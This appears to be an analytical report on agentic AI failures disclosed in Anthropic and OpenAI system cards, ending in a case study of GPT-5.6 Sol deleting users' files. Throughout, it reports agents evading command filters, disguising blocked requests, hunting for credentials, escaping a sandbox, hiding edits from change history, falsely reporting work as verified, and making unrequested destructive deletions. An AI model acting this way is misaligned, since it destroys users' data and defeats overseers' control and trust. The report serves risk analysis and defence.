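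OpenAI's copied tokens fit the pattern of missing access. So does a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit, a code change that carries a cryptographic signature. The agent reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the filesystem for tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The user may only have been expressing surprise, but the agent acted as if the reply had authorised the search.

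Deployers can act on this pattern without knowing how often it occurs. Before an unattended run, they can confirm that the agent has every login the job needs and set the scaffold to pause the job when a safety check is down.

Some examples also show which barriers are weak. At Anthropic, a security rule blocked commands such as `git`, and Mythos 5 got around it by storing the word in a variable. Anthropic's monitoring caught this workaround, which exploits a weakness in command filters that Zhong and colleagues had identified. A deployer who relies on such a filter should also restrict what the agent's account can do.

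### The sample of 886 uses

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives examples along with the size of the sample they came from. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a near-final version and had Claude screen the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic grouped the issues into clusters and published five examples, each with the size of its cluster. It chose them for severity, representativeness, breadth and ease of understanding.

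The number 886 therefore counts the uses that Anthropic searched, not the failures it found:

| Type of failure | Count | Share of 886 | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | Reported a software release as healthy while errors piled up |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% | Called a workflow verified without running it |
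| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% | Tried to credit its code to a person to avoid a second review |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% | Risked taking over a user's browser during a video meeting |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% | Reported a security flaw from a test it never ran |

Most of these failures are careless or false claims rather than overreach. They give context for OpenAI's equation case, since claiming that unfinished work was done was about twice as common in this sample as working around a block.

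The nine workarounds are the closest match to overreach. If the screening was accurate and the sample was random, the 95% interval for their true rate is about 0.5% to 1.9% of uses, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it drew the sample or report how often the screening was wrong. It also leaves out the permission modes, so a deployer can't tell how many of the nine would have happened under stricter settings.

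In the published workaround, a proposed code change needed approval from two people because an agent had written it. The agent had memory files that carry notes from one session to the next, and it had earlier saved an instruction there to list the human user as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It followed the instruction, but a permission check blocked the attempt. Saved notes can therefore carry a bad habit into later sessions. Deployers whose agents keep such notes should read them periodically and have the server determine who wrote a change.

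The same card says Anthropic's monitoring found similar behaviour, attempts to get around restrictions, in under 0.01% of completions, compared with 1.0% of uses in the sample. Both figures can be right. If each of the nine uses contained one such attempt, the figures would be consistent as long as uses averaged more than about 100 completions. But a reader who saw only "under 0.01%" would probably think the behaviour occurred in fewer than one use in 10,000, rather than one in 100.

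Anthropic published these examples to support its judgment that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers, not to warn customers. They begin on page 37, in a section on AI research and development, where someone seeking advice on permissions would have little reason to look.

### Why examples are worth publishing

Some events are too rare for any practical test to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses would have about an 8% chance of appearing in a sample of 886. Anthropic found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A replay of 54,218 tasks, the size of the one OpenAI ran for GPT-6 Astra, would have had roughly a 5% chance of including an event that rare.

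Yet a deployer can learn from a single case. In one of the cover-ups, the model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. Anyone who planned to use that history to reconstruct an agent's actions now has a reason to keep a separate log that the agent can't access. Keeping one takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if this never happens again.

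Incidents can also change a developer's own risk assessment. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Customers have good reason to read about incidents that are informative enough to change that rating.

### How examples mislead

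The main weakness is that OpenAI doesn't explain why it published those three summaries. They could be the worst cases, typical ones or the easiest to describe without revealing confidential work. OpenAI also doesn't say how many other summaries its monitor wrote or which permissions the agents had.

Even a stated selection rule can skew which examples a deployer sees. For a set of research failures in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic looked for cases that were representative of broader issues and "straightforward to share". The second criterion is reasonable for a company, but incidents that involve production systems, customer data or security are presumably the hardest to share, and deployers would most like to see those.

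The model in an example may also differ from the released one, as it did in nearly all the significant Mythos Preview incidents. The evaluation that took down everyone's jobs is good evidence that shared servers need separate permissions, but weak evidence about how often the released model would do the same.

A vivid case can make a rare failure seem common. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. That story is memorable, but the test had asked the model to escape and send a message. The model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which was less striking but which nobody had asked it to do.

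Someone who reads about a handful of strange incidents is at least as likely to make the opposite error and take them for isolated accidents. Anthropic mentions in passing in the Mythos 5 card that it flags 1–2% of its internal Claude Code sessions for destructive behaviour, which it calls rare in absolute terms. At that rate, a team that runs a hundred sessions a week would have one or two flagged every week, which would not feel rare, although Anthropic doesn't indicate how many of the flagged actions did lasting harm.

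Anthropic's system card also describes four sessions meant to represent its staff's typical experience, most of them chosen because they scored near the median for value. In one, the agent translated a set of test prompts and then force-pushed over a commit from a parallel session, which can erase someone else's work. Anthropic still judged the session largely successful. Four sessions are too few to give a rate, but this one shows that a potentially destructive action can go almost unnoticed in a job that otherwise went well.

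On balance, a single example can justify a control that takes little effort, such as a list of approved machine names, but not one that takes a lot of staff time, such as having an engineer watch every session.

### Turning an anecdote into evidence

An example would be much more informative if it came with the rule for selecting it, the number of sessions searched, the permission mode and the outcome. The table shows how fully each set of examples provides this information.

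| Examples | Selection rule | Sessions searched | Permission mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.6 summaries | No | No | No | Partly |
| Significant Mythos Preview incidents | Partly | Partly | In a few cases | Mostly |
| Five examples from the 886 uses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

One Mythos Preview incident shows why it helps to name the mode the agent was running in. An early version of auto mode blocked the agent from starting a process with elevated permissions. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same request, and auto mode blocked that too. Because the example includes the mode and the outcome, a deployer learns not only that the model may try again after a refusal, but also that this safeguard worked both times.

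Suppose OpenAI had added this invented note to the virtual-machine summary:

> We searched 200,000 internal sessions for destructive commands aimed at resources the user had not named. Our monitor found 12 cases, and this was the most severe. The agent had full access and needed no approval. The user could not recover the uncommitted work.

With the note, a deployer could tell that the example was extreme for its kind, that such cases turned up about once in 17,000 sessions, and that the session had no approval step, so none had failed. If an automatic reviewer had let the commands through, the example would be a reason to distrust the reviewer. The note contains nothing about the user's project, so confidentiality would be a poor reason to leave it out.

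Developers can also use example transcripts in experiments. When Anthropic resampled destructive Claude Code sessions with an early version of Mythos Preview, the model was generally less likely to do damage if it reasoned before its next step, apparently because reasoning drew its attention to the risks. This supports requiring the agent to write out what a destructive command will affect before issuing it. But OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts caused some of its serious misbehaviour, so a higher effort setting may not make a whole job safer.

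## How does a published rate translate into expected mishaps?

A deployer can convert a published rate into an expected number of mishaps by multiplying it by the amount of work the agent will do. If each session has a probability *p* of going wrong, the expected number of mishaps in *n* sessions is *np*. If the sessions are also independent, the chance of at least one mishap is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every session goes well.

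Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's July rate of serious misbehaviour at 0.00251. The table applies the formulas to that rate and to the two rates from OpenAI's September replay of 54,218 tasks, treating each session as a single replayed turn.

| Estimate | Rate | Expected in 100 sessions | Chance of at least one in 100 | Expected in 1,000 sessions | Chance of at least one in 1,000 |
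|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 0.251% | 0.25 | 22% | 2.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | 0.135% | 0.13 | 13% | 1.3 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 0.063% | 0.06 | 6% | 0.6 | 47% |

At the July rate, someone who runs five sessions a week has a 22% chance of a serious mishap within 20 weeks. A team that runs 1,000 sessions in the same period has a 92% chance.

For teams that run many sessions, the expected number of mishaps is a better way to compare models than the chance of at least one. Over 10,000 sessions, that chance is above 99% for both Sol and Astra, even at the September rates, but Sol would cause about 13 mishaps and Astra about 6.

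### What the rate counts

These percentages are not forecasts of data loss, because severity level 3 covers much more than data deletion and OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown. Over 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one destructive turn would be about 22% if a tenth of Sol's flagged turns in July were destructive, and about 72% if half were, rather than 92%.

A tenth is a guess, but the published examples suggest that destructive cases are a minority. In the four flagged Astra turns that OpenAI describes, the agent deleted nothing. It took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, weakened a check on production releases, wrote directly to a database it had been denied access to, and gave a recurring agent far more permissions than it needed. Of the three incidents in the July card, only the virtual-machine cleanup destroyed anything.

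The risk per session also depends on how many turns it has. A turn is the agent's whole response to one user message, including its tool calls. If a session has ten turns and each carries the July rate, the risk per session is about 2.5%, and 100 such sessions are as risky as 1,000 one-turn sessions.

Later turns may also be riskier than early ones. In OpenAI's test of dots on chains of related tasks, moderate oversteps appeared in 8.6% of seven-task chains and 19.7% of twelve-task chains. If every task carried the same independent risk, the first figure would imply about 14% for twelve tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of chains, so the excess could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a long session is only as risky as several short ones combined.

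### Errors by the monitor

For rare events, the true rate is roughly the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the share of real cases that the monitor catches. OpenAI gives neither of these numbers alongside its coding estimate, and they make a large difference:

- One false alarm per 1,000 harmless turns would lower the July chance of at least one mishap over 1,000 sessions from 92% to 78%.
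- Missing half of all real cases would raise it to over 99%.

Comparisons between models are safer only if the monitor works equally well on both, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. In a separate test of whether monitors can detect destructive actions, Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautions that this makes the deletions easier to observe, but not necessarily more common. If Sol was as explicit in the replayed sessions as in this test, part of its July increase came from better detection.

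The bias may run the other way for Astra, because OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the 53% fall in flags would correspond to a real fall of about 38%.

### Sessions that go wrong together

The formula for the chance of at least one mishap assumes that sessions are independent, but a team's sessions share code, prompts and configuration mistakes. Suppose that one deployer in ten has a setup that makes the agent misbehave in 2.51% of sessions, and the other nine have no risk. The average rate is still 0.251%, or about 2.5 mishaps per 1,000 sessions. But only about 10% of deployers would have any mishaps in 1,000 sessions, and they would average about 25 each.

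Real differences are surely less extreme, but the example shows why the expected count is more dependable than the 92%. It also gives deployers a reason to stop similar jobs after a first mishap until someone has found the cause, because the same cause may soon produce several more.

### From a hard test to ordinary work

The July card contains two failure rates for Sol that differ by a factor of about 68. Sol destroyed planted data in 17% of tasks on the overwrite test and misbehaved seriously in about 0.25% of replayed turns. The gap would be wider if the 0.25% figure covered only destruction.

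Most of the gap probably comes from how often the agent meets a trap. OpenAI planted one in every test task, whereas few ordinary sessions contain one. A deployer can use the test rate by estimating the missing number:

ordinary rate = share of sessions with such a trap × failure rate when there is one

If programmers edit the same files as the agent in one session out of 50, the estimate is 2% × 17% = 0.34%, or about one overwrite in 300 sessions. That is probably too high, because the testers chose places where the model was likely to make a mistake. But the 2% depends on how the team's own programmers work, which the team can observe.

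No fixed factor converts a test rate into a rate for ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives both rates for prohibited content from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The difficult prompts in the table came from real conversations in which earlier models had failed.

| Prohibited content | Failures on difficult prompts | Share of real turns | Ratio |
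|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | – |

Applying the ratio for sexual content to violence would overestimate the real rate twentyfold. In the last two rows, GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt but still produced prohibited content in real use. These figures are for chat, but coding tasks vary at least as much, so the factor of 68 can't be used to convert any other test result.

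Instructions can change a rate by a similar amount. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it, a thirtyfold difference. A deployer therefore needs to know how clearly the test instructions stated the limits before applying a rate to their own prompts.

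### How wording can hide a change

When a score is close to perfect, even a small drop can mean a large increase in failures. In the July card, Sol's avoidance score was 6% lower than GPT-5.5's, which OpenAI describes as "slightly below", but Sol failed about 40% more often. That means 50 more overwrites per 1,000 tasks like those in the test.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI describes a change of about the same relative size much more clearly. It forecasts that prohibited sexual content will increase by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and calls the relative increase notable. Because the card gives both rates, readers can judge whether the increase is worrying.

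The problem is worst at the top of the scale. The confirmation score for financial transactions fell from 1.00 for GPT-5.5 to 0.98 for Sol. Allowing for rounding, the failure rate rose from at most 0.5% to at least 1.5%, so it at least tripled. With few test cases, that increase could easily be chance.

Relative changes can also make an improvement sound larger than it is. Astra's 53% reduction in serious flags amounts to about 0.7 fewer per 1,000 turns. A company that runs a million turns a month would see about 700 fewer flags, while a hobbyist would barely notice the difference. The simplest way to avoid being misled is to subtract any success score from 1 to get the failure rate, then multiply each model's failure rate by one's own volume.

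### What a zero rules out

If an agent gets through *n* independent runs without a failure, its true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a mishap.

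OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of 0.00% for dots in a 151-task test with misleading notifications, which might tempt an agent to act beyond what the user authorised. With that many tasks, the upper bound on the true rate is about 2%, or one task in 50, so the two decimal places suggest far more precision than the test can provide.

Another zero in the same card is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a data-labelling job and explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.015%. Both results would appear as 0% in a table, but the second has an upper bound more than 100 times lower.

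The rule also depends on what counts as a run. OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious emails that tried to provoke unauthorised actions, such as forwarding private mail or diverting payments, and saw no successful attacks. Counting each email as a run gives an upper bound of about 0.02%. But the emails arrived in only 100 simulated inboxes, and an agent that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones in the same inbox. Counting each inbox as a run is more cautious and gives an upper bound of 3%.

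Deployers can apply the rule to their own logs. A team with 500 sessions and no serious mishaps can exclude rates above 0.6%, but its record doesn't show that it is safer than OpenAI's July estimate of 0.25%. At that rate, a team would still see no serious mishaps in 500 sessions 28% of the time.

Low rates are also less reassuring when the model suspects a test. Apollo saw signs of this in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on reasoning effort. Partly for that reason, Apollo considers the low misbehaviour rates it found weak evidence.

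### How well simulated rates have predicted real ones

The best evidence comes from ChatGPT conversations rather than coding. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its simulation's forecasts, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 turns would typically go with a real rate between about 7 and 15. For the 13 types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, compared with 7 for tests that used difficult prompts.

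Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that roughly preserves that order will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

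The planned statistical comparison likewise showed no overall advantage over reusing the old rates. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It helped mainly where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a deployer most needs a warning. When a new model seems similar to the old one, the old model's measured rate may be as good a guide as the forecast.

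Some forecasts were badly wrong. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. That is worrying for coding agents, whose work depends much more on files, servers and tools.

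For coding, the paper describes replaying GPT-5.4's internal sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, using a pool of about 120,000 sessions, which gave rates close to the real ones. This shows that the simulator can reproduce a known rate, but it doesn't test forecasting. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but doesn't compare them with what happened later. OpenAI saw similar increases when its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but that evidence comes from the same company.

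A customer's work will differ from that of OpenAI's staff, and there is only indirect evidence of how much this matters. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The error could easily be larger for coding, because companies differ in their tools and permissions as well as in what they ask for.

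OpenAI also doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A company that runs a million turns a month could therefore have up to five mishaps of the same kind each month that the simulation would probably have missed. New kinds of failure are a further risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused internal access to it.

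### Adjusting a rate to one's own work

Suppose a web shop sends GPT-5.6 Sol 400 coding requests a month and wants to know how much to spend on preventing data loss. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Count the work in the developer's unit. The shop's 400 requests a month are 4,800 turns a year. At the September rate of 0.135%, that gives about 6.5 serious flags.
2. Keep only the relevant harm. If a tenth of the flags involve destruction, the shop should expect 0.65 destructive events a year. Since the tenth is a guess, it is worth repeating the calculation with a half.
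3. Leave out work in which permissions make the harm impossible. If half the requests run without write access to anything irreplaceable, 0.32 events remain, which means a 28% chance of at least one in a year. The team shouldn't make a further deduction for an approval step or automatic reviewer unless the developer measured the rate without one, because the same safeguard could count twice.
4. Widen the estimate. The July and September rates for Sol already differ by a factor of almost two, and the worst chat forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. For coding in an unfamiliar setting, a factor of ten in each direction seems reasonable, which gives a range of 0.03 to 3.2 events a year.
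5. Multiply by the cost of a loss and compare the result with the cost of each precaution. If losing the order database would cost $20,000, the expected loss is about $6,500 a year, with a range of $650 to $65,000. A backup that costs $500 a year and prevents nearly all of that loss is worth buying even at the bottom of the range. Paying an engineer $60 an hour to watch each of the 2,400 risky requests for ten minutes would cost $24,000, which makes sense only if the true risk is nearly four times the central estimate. If the shop could not survive the loss, it should plan for the top of the range.
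6. Update the estimate from the shop's own logs, but slowly. A year without a loss covers 2,400 risky requests and excludes only rates above 0.125%. The top of the shop's range was 0.135%, so one clean year is hardly a reason to cancel the backup.

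## Could users have foreseen the GPT-5.6 file deletions from its system card?

A careful reader of the GPT-5.6 system card could have expected some users to lose data, because OpenAI described that kind of failure and advised supervision. But the card didn't show which setting made data loss most likely. OpenAI named the setting a week after release, when several people had already reported losing data.

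| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Users of the Codex app for Windows begin reporting mass deletions with earlier models |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners and publishes a preview card |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally, with the full card |
| July 10 | Matt Shumer reports losing almost all the files on his Mac |
| July 13 | Bruno Lemos reports losing a production database |
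| By July 15 | Joey Kudish reports deletions from his home directory |
| July 16 | OpenAI explains the deletions and promises a post-mortem |
| August 19–20 | Websites report OpenAI's fixes |

The warning was public for 13 days before the general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) included the advice to supervise the agent and the example of the wrongly deleted virtual machines. During the preview, only organisations approved by the US government could use the models, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so everyone else had time to read the warning before they could run Sol. The full card repeated the section on coding agents almost word for word.

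### What the three users reported

Shumer, a technology investor, was using Sol in Ultra mode, in which the model delegates work to several agents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given it a cleanup task. A sub-agent reviewing the work got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that force-deleted his home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings. By the time Shumer stopped the process, most of the files were gone. He acknowledged using full access, which turns the sandbox off.

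Lemos, a software developer, lost the contents of a live database. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes a screenshot in which the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests run a program together with its database, and they often empty the tables first so every run starts from the same state. It isn't clear what Lemos had asked for, or why a test on his own machine could reach the live database. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he too was using full access.

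Kudish's agent finished its task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. He said the agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which began deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, counts his case among the full-access incidents, but Ticong's account doesn't mention his permission mode, so that detail is less certain.

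These details come from the users' own posts and, for Shumer and Lemos, from screenshots of what the agent wrote. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed. OpenAI later confirmed a pattern of deletions but named no users. Shumer's account has the most support because it closely matches the cause OpenAI described.

The three cases also involve different kinds of failure. Shumer had asked for a cleanup, and his agent slipped by cleaning up the wrong folder. Kudish's agent overstepped by starting a cleanup at all, then slipped by using the wrong path. Lemos's case could be either an overstep or a slip, depending on whether he had asked for tests.

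### How a cleanup reaches the wrong folder

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation on July 16 in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often when full access was on and there was no sandbox or auto review.

The mistake involves `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. Many programs look there for their settings. An agent that wants to run a program without touching the user's real settings can temporarily point `$HOME` at an empty folder. The deletion could then happen like this:

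1. The agent sets `$HOME` to a temporary folder and runs the program.
2. It finishes and decides to delete the temporary folder.
3. It issues a command to delete `$HOME`.
4. The variable has gone back to its original value, so the command deletes the real home directory.

Sottiaux's post doesn't explain why the new value doesn't persist. One common reason is that a variable set for a single command doesn't carry over to the next one.

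In Shumer's case, the reported command contained the full path of his home directory rather than the variable, so a filter that rejects only commands with unclear variables might have let it through, but checking whether the target was someone's home directory would have stopped it.

Sottiaux's explanation probably doesn't account for Lemos's loss, because deleting a home directory would not normally empty the tables of a production database. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also changed Sottiaux's "most commonly" to "almost always". His original wording allows for more deletions in other modes.

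### How rare is "extremely rarely"?

Sottiaux added that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). That phrase and "a handful" are all OpenAI seems to have published about their frequency, and neither comes with a number of sessions or users.

The missing denominator matters a great deal because the risk was concentrated in sessions that ran with full access and no review. Suppose, hypothetically, that five deletions occurred in a million Codex sessions. Most people would call that rate, one in 200,000, extremely rare. But if all five occurred in the 5% of sessions that ran with full access and no review, the rate in those sessions was one in 10,000. Someone who ran ten of them a day could expect to lose a home directory about once every three years.

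The handful also includes only cases that OpenAI heard about and investigated. Deletions are probably under-reported because, as one Slashdot reader argued, most victims would not post about them and some employers would forbid it. The reader concluded that deletions can't be extremely rare if some reach the internet, but with enough users, even a tiny rate would produce several public complaints a week.

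The system card reports about one serious misbehaviour in 400 replayed turns, but OpenAI did not publish the share that involved deletion, so this rate is not enough to tell whether users could have foreseen the file deletions.

### The post-mortem and the fixes

On July 16 Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem within days, but a shorter account of the cause and the fixes appears to have followed in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three changes: OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and added safety training against destructive behaviour. The article gives no deletion rate before or after the fixes.

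The instruction targets the exact mistake Sottiaux described, while the checks can also catch deletions with other causes. Vaughan reports that OpenAI had already widened Codex's detection of forced deletions on July 16, the day of the explanation.

The instruction also partly reverses OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 without the extra cautious prompting it gave earlier models. A week after release, OpenAI was planning to add guidance to the developer message, the standing instructions Codex sends to the model.

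Deletions with other causes continued. On August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to audit files from earlier sessions and lost the whole home directory. Vaughan explains in *Data as Code* (2026) that one of those files contained Codex's own safety instructions, including an example of a destructive command, and the command-line program Bash ran the text as code. A sandbox or a check on the command's target might have prevented this, but better handling of `$HOME` by the model would not have.

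In November, a user called lasertiger reported more than $10,000 in costs after asking the newer GPT-6 Sol to reboot a server (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). This is one user's account of a different model, so it's weak evidence about whether the August fixes worked.

OpenAI could also have added the July findings to the card on August 6, when it published an update about new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI noted in the update that Codex was still running the July models. But the update has no section on destructive actions or coding agents, and it gave Codex users no new information about the deletions, which had happened a month earlier.

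### Comparing the card with the deletions

| Question | System card, July 9 | OpenAI's explanation, July 16 |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | The agent goes beyond the request and may delete important data | The agent deletes the user's home directory |
| How often? | About one replayed turn in 400 for all serious misbehaviour, shown in a chart | "A handful" of reports, "extremely rarely" |
| In which permission mode? | Not stated | Most commonly full access, with no sandbox or auto review |
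| Why? | Eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions | A mistake with the `$HOME` variable |
| What should users do? | Supervise the agent, particularly over long trajectories | Use safer permission modes |

The card didn't report the permission mode alongside its rate, and the July statement gave the mode but no rate. A deployer needs both for the same sessions, so someone deciding whether to turn off the sandbox still can't work out how much the risk would rise.

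The advice also changed. Supervision and permission modes work at different times. A sandbox or an approval prompt acts before a command runs, but with full access and no approvals, a supervisor sees the command only once it is running. Shumer noticed the deletion and stopped it, but still lost most of his files.

Neither column covers sub-agents, although two of the three reports involved them. When one agent passes a path to another, it may not mention that the folder was supposed to be temporary. The card's coding results don't separate Ultra mode from ordinary use, so a reader could not have known whether delegation made mistakes more likely.

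### Why OpenAI's tests probably missed this mistake

OpenAI's two most relevant measurements would probably not have counted a deletion like Shumer's, based on their published methods. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The overwrite test covered only changes planted in the agent's workspace, and a home directory normally lies outside that workspace. An agent could get a perfect score by protecting every planted change and still be prone to deleting the wrong temporary folder.

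The monitor for the replayed coding sessions relied mainly on written reasoning, so it could have missed cases where an agent confused two folders and wrote only that it was removing temporary files. The monitor could still have caught some cases, because OpenAI includes carelessness with destructive actions among the behaviours it looks for.

The simulation may also have hidden the mistake. If the model that simulated command results also treated `$HOME` as pointing to the temporary folder, its output would have shown a successful cleanup. OpenAI's staff would also have been less likely to find the problem in daily work if they usually ran Codex inside the sandbox.

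If this inference is right, a more precise rate would not have helped much with this failure, because OpenAI could have published exact counts and margins of error and still left out accidental deletions of home directories. A breakdown by permission mode could still have helped, because a sandbox blocks a forbidden deletion whether or not the agent intended it.

### Did the users have fair warning?

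The case for blaming the users is fairly strong. OpenAI put the warning about overreach on the card's first page, in a list of the six most important things to know. Full access was not the default. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes an Auto preset in which Codex works freely in the project folder but asks before editing files outside it. Shumer and Lemos were both using a mode without that protection. Several Slashdot readers blamed the users, and one said their own agents work only on copies.

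Lemos had seen the risk in someone else's case before he lost his own database. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, citing The Register, reports that he had defended the model after Shumer's loss and blamed the permissions.

The card's warning was arguably too general to make users change a setting. The warning sentence on the first page follows two sentences about cyberattacks and ends with a reassurance that absolute rates remain low. The section on coding agents, which starts on page 18, doesn't mention full access or recommend the sandbox. A user who read everything in the card about coding could reasonably have decided to keep full access and watch what the agent did.

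Users who choose full access also aren't agreeing to lose their files. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI does not want the system to behave this way even in that mode. People turn on full access for ordinary reasons, such as the Windows user who did so in March because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts.

Some users may not have chosen full access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, lists a fix to stop full access from turning on unintentionally. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how many people were affected.

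The users had good reason to distrust full access, but they would not have learned that from the card. Clearer wording might not have been enough, since Lemos didn't change his setup even after a colleague's disaster three days earlier. A check that blocks the deletion of a home directory in every mode protects people who never read the card.

### What a careful reader could have done on July 9

A user relying only on the card could have stayed with GPT-5.5 for work near irreplaceable data, told Sol what was off limits, avoided prompts that urge the agent to keep going, and watched long jobs. OpenAI directly advised only watching long jobs, so a reader would have had to infer the other precautions.

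Of these steps, only avoiding Sol altogether would have done much for Shumer. A rule against deleting personal files doesn't help when the agent is trying to delete temporary ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* pointed to the card's remark about persistent prompts, but none of the three accounts shows that the user had written one. An explicit limit might have helped Kudish more, since his agent began a cleanup that nobody had requested.

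Staying with an older model offered only partial protection. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (telecartme, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, contains about a dozen reports of mass deletions, mostly with GPT-5.4. One user lost about 370 GB and another about 700 GB. Most users who stated their permission mode had turned on full access, and OpenAI staff advised caution with that setting in the same thread.

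That thread was a better guide to the July deletions than the card was. It linked the losses to a setting that readers could change, and several of the losses began, like Shumer's, with a request to clean up files. The reports are still weak evidence for a rate, because they are unverified and the first user suspected the Windows app rather than the model. But users don't need a rate to decide against giving an agent full access for a cleanup job that the default mode can handle.

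A reader who combined the card with the documentation and the forum could therefore have sensibly decided on release day to keep the sandbox and auto review on and to keep production passwords away from the agent. The sandbox would very probably have saved Shumer's files, as long as his home directory was not the project folder. With network access off, the default for local work, it would also have kept Lemos's agent from reaching a database on a remote server.

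The sandbox may not prevent every deletion. One user in the March thread reported a mass deletion under default permissions, after an error message about the sandbox. Vaughan found no such case among the July reports, but there were few of them. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against this remaining risk. Another user in the thread reported that an agent wiped a second drive in the same computer, so a backup on an attached disk might not have survived.

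## Could users have foreseen the database deletions by Claude-based agents?

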